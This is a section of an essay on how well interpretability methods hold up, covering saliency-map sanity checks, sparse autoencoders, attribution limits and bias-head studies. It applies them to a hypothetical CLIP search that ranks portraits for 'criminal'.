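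| Test | What the tester does | The claim is in trouble if |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised weights | Draws the same heat map for a scrambled copy of CLIP | The map still highlights the backdrop |
| Predicted intervention | Replaces the backdrop and scores the portrait again | The score doesn't fall by roughly the predicted amount |
| Matched random control | Alters other areas of the same size | The score falls just as much |
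| Rival hypothesis | Keeps the backdrop but changes the flat lighting that usually comes with it | The score follows the lighting |

### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, and redrew the heat maps each time. A scrambled network can't recognise anything, so a map that explains what the trained network learned should change. Maps based on plain gradients did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly did. The Guided Backpropagation maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any trained model.

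The same team also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and some methods still produced maps that looked sensible. Integrated gradients averages the gradients between a blank picture and the real one, then multiplies the average by the picture itself, so the picture's shapes can appear in the map whatever the network does. A bird's outline stayed visible after the researchers scrambled several blocks of layers, although the positive and negative values no longer matched the original map. A face-shaped heat map for "criminal" could arise in the same way.

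*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the pictures and the task. When each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed. A tightly cropped portrait may therefore be a poor test, because there is little besides the face to highlight, and a grid of several portraits would be better. Researchers still use the original version, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), where the maps of a transformer designed to be easier to interpret changed greatly after randomisation. Passing the test shows that a map depends on what the model learned, but the map can still misrepresent it.

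*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the idea to other kinds of explanation. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had run many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper gives a similar example with a language model with random weights. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal numbers could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance.

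Even a random network passes on some information about its input, so a classifier might detect beards from the numbers inside CLIP even if CLIP doesn't use beards to match portraits with "criminal". Chance can also produce false positives, as it did with the salmon. A search through all 384 attention heads of ViT-L/14 at the usual 5% significance threshold would flag about 19 of them even if none were related to crime.

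### Sparse features and random ones

Sparse autoencoders need a random control too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained four kinds of autoencoder on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, which would normally count as a good result. Yet three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all common ones. A feature for mugshots would probably be rare, so an autoencoder could miss it.

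They then trained autoencoders on the activations of real language models, but kept some parts random. In one version, each feature's direction stayed at its random starting value. In another, it could move only while its cosine similarity to the starting value was at least 0.8. These partly random versions did nearly as well as ordinary ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on a test of how well a language model could describe the features, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on making targeted changes to the model's output.

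A high score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts the model uses. Training may still add something, since a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can have a learned part 0.6 times as long as the whole (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). The results come from language models, so someone would have to repeat the comparison for CLIP.

### Measures that disagree

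It isn't clear how to measure whether a feature of an image encoder is interpretable. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual measures on 27 combinations of autoencoder, image encoder and photo collection. The encoders were a standard vision transformer, DINOv2 and the original SigLIP.

The researchers also adapted a score from work on language models. They divided each picture into 16 squares and had one model caption each square. A language model then received the captions from five pictures, along with how strongly a feature had responded to each square, and guessed what the feature stood for. It used this guess to predict the feature's response to ten other pictures. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses.

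The average score was between 0.02 and 0.43, although the autoencoders rebuilt the embeddings very accurately. The new score showed no strong correlation with any of the usual measures, including one meant to capture whether each feature stands for a single concept. Most of the usual measures didn't agree with one another either. Whether a researcher finds a "mugshot" feature interpretable may therefore depend mostly on which measure they choose.

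When the researchers shuffled the captions, the new score fell from 0.35 to about zero, as it should. The language model's scores correlated at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87) with those of 16 people who did the same task, but this check covered only two features ("branches" and "water") and 14 usable pictures. A low score may also reflect poor captions rather than a poor feature.

### Checking features against labels and edits

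In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used labels that people had already given to photographs, such as the pattern on a bird's belly. For each label, they looked for up to three features that together were active on the labelled pictures and inactive on the rest. They also made pairs of pictures that differed in only one respect. They used an image generator to change a solid belly to a striped one, for example, or to remove an umbrella from a street scene, and checked the results by hand.

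Their edit score measures whether the matched features respond correctly:

$$\text{score}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the share of pairs in which the added attribute's features switch on, minus the share in which they switch off. $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same difference for the removed attribute. If the "striped" features switch on in 60 of 100 pairs and off in 5, while the "solid" features switch on in 5 and off in 40, the score is 0.55 − (−0.35) = 0.90. If the edits had no effect on the features, the score would be zero.

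The researchers compared autoencoders trained on CLIP embeddings with an untrained autoencoder and with random activations. On both of the researchers' own measures, the untrained autoencoder and the random activations scored much lower. Scores on a common measure of whether features represent single concepts hardly changed, and on another measure the untrained autoencoder scored higher than the trained ones.

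A good match with the labels didn't guarantee a correct response to edits. In one type of autoencoder, the match on bird pictures kept improving as the number of features grew to 2,048, while the edit score peaked early and then dropped steeply. On street scenes and other everyday photographs, the two measures had little or no positive relationship. Someone who finds a feature that is active on mugshots should therefore also edit a mugshot into an ordinary portrait of the same man and check whether the feature switches off. Birds and umbrellas are easier to label than anything connected with "criminal", so a study of portraits may get worse results.

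### A rival explanation for "bias heads"

An explanation can outperform random controls and still be mislabeled. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) examines a method for finding attention heads responsible for social bias in language models. The models answer questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. An answer counts as unfair if it picks a group and fair if it declines to. The method scores each head on both sets of answers and ablates the heads that score high only on the unfair ones.

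Unfair answers tend to be short, because naming a group takes fewer words than explaining why one won't. Alam therefore built a second map of the heads by comparing long answers with short ones, regardless of fairness. The two maps correlated at −0.95 in Qwen-2.5-7B and −0.77 in Llama-3.1-8B. Four other checks also suggested that the "bias heads" were really responding to length.

That conclusion was wrong, as an experiment soon showed. Alam put the same 60 questions to Qwen with four different instructions, which produced long unfair answers and short fair ones as well as the usual kinds:

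| Instruction | Correlation of head score with length | Correlation of head score with the label "unfair" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | −0.679 | +0.780 |
| Think step by step | +0.224 | +0.615 |
| Explain in detail | −0.277 | +0.387 |
| Use one short sentence | −0.025 | +0.725 |

If the heads responded to length, the middle column would show a consistent pattern, but the sign changes from one instruction to another. Among the one-sentence answers, length explained only about 1% of the variation in the score. The strong overall correlation came mainly from differences between the instructions, which alone explained 64% of the variation.

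The last column seems to support the original claim that the heads respond to unfairness, but they might simply respond to a word like "women". An answer has to name a group to count as unfair, and the short refusals rarely named one. Of the 60 one-sentence answers, 59 either named a group and were labeled "unfair", or named no group and were not. Further analysis of the same answers could not separate the two explanations.

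Ablating the chosen heads didn't make the answers fairer in any usable run. One run seemed to cut unfair answers by 12.7 percentage points, but 31% of its output was unclassifiable, so the ablation had damaged the model. Ablating different random sets of heads from the same layers produced shares of unfair answers in Qwen ranging from 64% to 100%, compared with 76% for the unaltered model, so a single random set would have been almost useless as a control.

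To check that the experiment could detect an effect, Alam ablated the heads that scored high only on fair answers. Across the two models, 21 answers changed from fair to unfair and none changed the other way. The study is small, though, and used 60 questions to choose heads, compared with 2,516 in the original work. This method hasn't located bias in particular heads, but another method might.

### What carries over to image encoders

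Features that almost always occur together can also mislead anyone studying CLIP's heads. If nearly all the men in a set of photographs have short hair and nearly all the women have long hair, a score for "gender heads" can't distinguish gender from hair length. More photographs of the same kind wouldn't help, but counterfactual images would, because they can show men with long hair and women with short hair. Alam's instructions supplied the missing combinations for long and short answers in the same way. Answer length isn't a problem with CLIP, which writes no answers, and the wording of a query can't affect its image encoder.

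If an ablation ruins the image encoder, the search ranks images almost at random, which looks fair when the collection is balanced. This is another reason to repeat the "red bicycle" search after averaging out heads. The comparison with random heads also needs at least ten random sets of heads from the same layers, with the full range of results reported.

### A proved limit on attribution

Some limits are mathematical. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that are "complete", meaning that the values for all the features add up to the difference between the score for the real input and the score for a baseline such as a black picture:

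$$\sum_j \phi_j=f(x)-f(r)$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the value for feature $j$, $x$ is the real input and $r$ is the baseline. The methods are also "linear", which means that if a model adds up separate effects, each feature's value depends only on its own effect. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method from game theory, have both properties. So does the contrastive map for "criminal" and "person" described earlier, because it applies integrated gradients to the difference between two scores.

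This example uses three invented models and a portrait in which only the backdrop's brightness can vary, from 0 (black) upwards. The backdrop's actual brightness is 0.6.

| Backdrop brightness | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 (the real portrait) | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Attribution to the backdrop | +0.06 | +0.06 | −0.06 |

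When there is only one feature, completeness requires its attribution to equal the portrait's score minus the baseline's. Models A and B get the same attribution, but a slightly lighter backdrop raises the score in A and lowers it in B. Models A and C respond identically to small changes, yet their attributions have opposite signs. Someone who knows only the attribution can't tell whether lightening the backdrop would help or harm the man in the portrait.

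Bilodeau and colleagues prove a limit on what the attributions can show about any feature of any input, as long as the model could be any member of a reasonably flexible family, such as neural networks. Whatever rule people use to read the attributions, its guaranteed rate of detecting an effect and its guaranteed rate of correctly ruling one out add up to at most 1, the same total as tossing a coin.

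This describes the worst case, which trained networks might not reach, so the researchers tested real networks on three sets of small images. They checked whether each method could predict how the output would change if one pixel became somewhat lighter or darker. SHAP, integrated gradients and the simpler methods all did about as well as guessing, though the test was hard because single pixels seldom matter much. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit, which affects even very simple functions when several features vary together, and shows that attributing the output to groups of features can avoid it. For a portrait, that would mean treating the whole backdrop or the whole beard as one feature.

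### Finding a bias nobody mentioned

Explanations are most valuable when they reveal something nobody suspected. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations do this. They planted irrelevant cues in training pictures, such as a hospital tag on X-rays of young children's hands, and confirmed that the resulting models relied on the cues.

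They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants received a warning about possible irrelevant cues and others didn't. The table gives the median answer for a model that relied on such a cue, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely):

| What people saw besides the predictions | Not warned | Warned |
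|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Only concept scores led people to reject the flawed model, and only when people had been warned. The explanations were still of some use without a warning. Unwarned people who saw heat maps or concept scores gave a sound model a median rating of 4 and the flawed model a 3, which suggests that something about the flawed model made them hesitate.

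The heat maps also gave false alarms, often highlighting the hospital tag when the researchers added it to pictures given to a model that didn't rely on it. Neither the heat maps nor the concept scores could reliably reveal a blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there. Camera grain or soft focus might likewise affect the ranking for "criminal" without being detected. People who already suspect racial bias may find it but miss a cause they hadn't considered.

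### In defence of narrow questions

Defenders of these methods can reply that an explanation need not answer every question. In the invented example, the attribution of 0.06 is exactly right about what would happen under model A or B if the backdrop turned black. It misleads only those who use it to predict the effect of a small change. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that plain gradients can be used to determine reliably whether the score is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in one feature, but not how it responds to larger changes.

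The user study also suggests that a heat map can help confirm that the model relies on a visible cue, but only if the tester already suspects that cue, chooses pictures that contain it and asks about the right label. Because of the false alarms, the tester should then check the result by editing the pictures.

Once the question is precise enough, it may be simpler to query the model repeatedly than to use an attribution method. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries can show whether a small change to ten pixels matters, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, provided that the score can't change too abruptly. The FairFace audit scored more pictures than that for each word. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so heat maps and concept lists remain useful for deciding which features to test.

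People who explain a search result need to state which question they are answering. For example, someone can check the claim that replacing a portrait's backdrop lowers its rank for "criminal" from 3rd to 140th. A single test of this kind could not support the much broader claim that the model associates crime with mugshots.

### When several explanations fit

Even a precise question may have more than one good answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible part of it, and they found 85 parts that each computed XOR perfectly alone. On average, each of these parts could be consistently interpreted as a sequence of logical steps in about 536 ways.

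CLIP is far larger than the toy networks, which the researchers acknowledge may not be representative. Larger toy networks had more explanations, but networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer, and CLIP learned to match a wide variety of captions. Nobody can count the possible explanations in a network of that size. But the same problem arises when people describe embeddings, since the portrait can be described equally well as "man" plus "mugshot framing" or as "male inmate".

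An edit can decide between two explanations when they predict different results. If they predict the same result for every feasible edit, no experiment will show which one is right. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that assume different underlying quantities but predict the same motions. An explanation can still be useful for prediction and control without being the only one. But presenting "male inmate" as the concept CLIP used would be misleading when another description fits equally well.

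### What outsiders can't establish

People outside a commercial search service can change the query and, if the service accepts uploads, the pictures, but they can't scramble the model's weights or average out its attention heads. Suppose an outsider uploads uncaptioned, matched portraits of a man who appears Black in one version and White in the other, and the Black version consistently ranks higher for "criminal". With enough pairs and proper controls, that would be strong evidence that the change in appearance affects the ranking.

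If a search for "criminal" ranks the Black version of a portrait above another version, the result doesn't show why. The image encoder might score the Black version higher, or it might score both alike and a reranker might move one up. The service might also generate its own captions and search those. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the general point that quite different explanations can account for the same inputs and outputs. More searches can rule out some explanations, but only the service's records of each stage can show where the difference arose. Tracing it to training data would require access to that data too.

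If race consistently affects the ranking, the person in the portrait has good reason to complain, whichever component produces the effect. Finding that component still matters for fixing the problem.

### An explanation is not a justification

A police officer who searches video for a "criminal" might get a man's face as the top result, with an explanation that has passed every test in this section. The explanation could establish that his beard and the grey wall behind him raised the image's score, but not that he had done anything wrong, because the score doesn't depend on any record of what he did.

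Learning that the man's portrait ranked first because of a wall is a reason to disregard the result, but the officer might trust it more because it comes with an explanation. Treating the man as a suspect would require evidence about his conduct, such as a witness or a court record, and that evidence would be just as strong if his portrait had ranked last.
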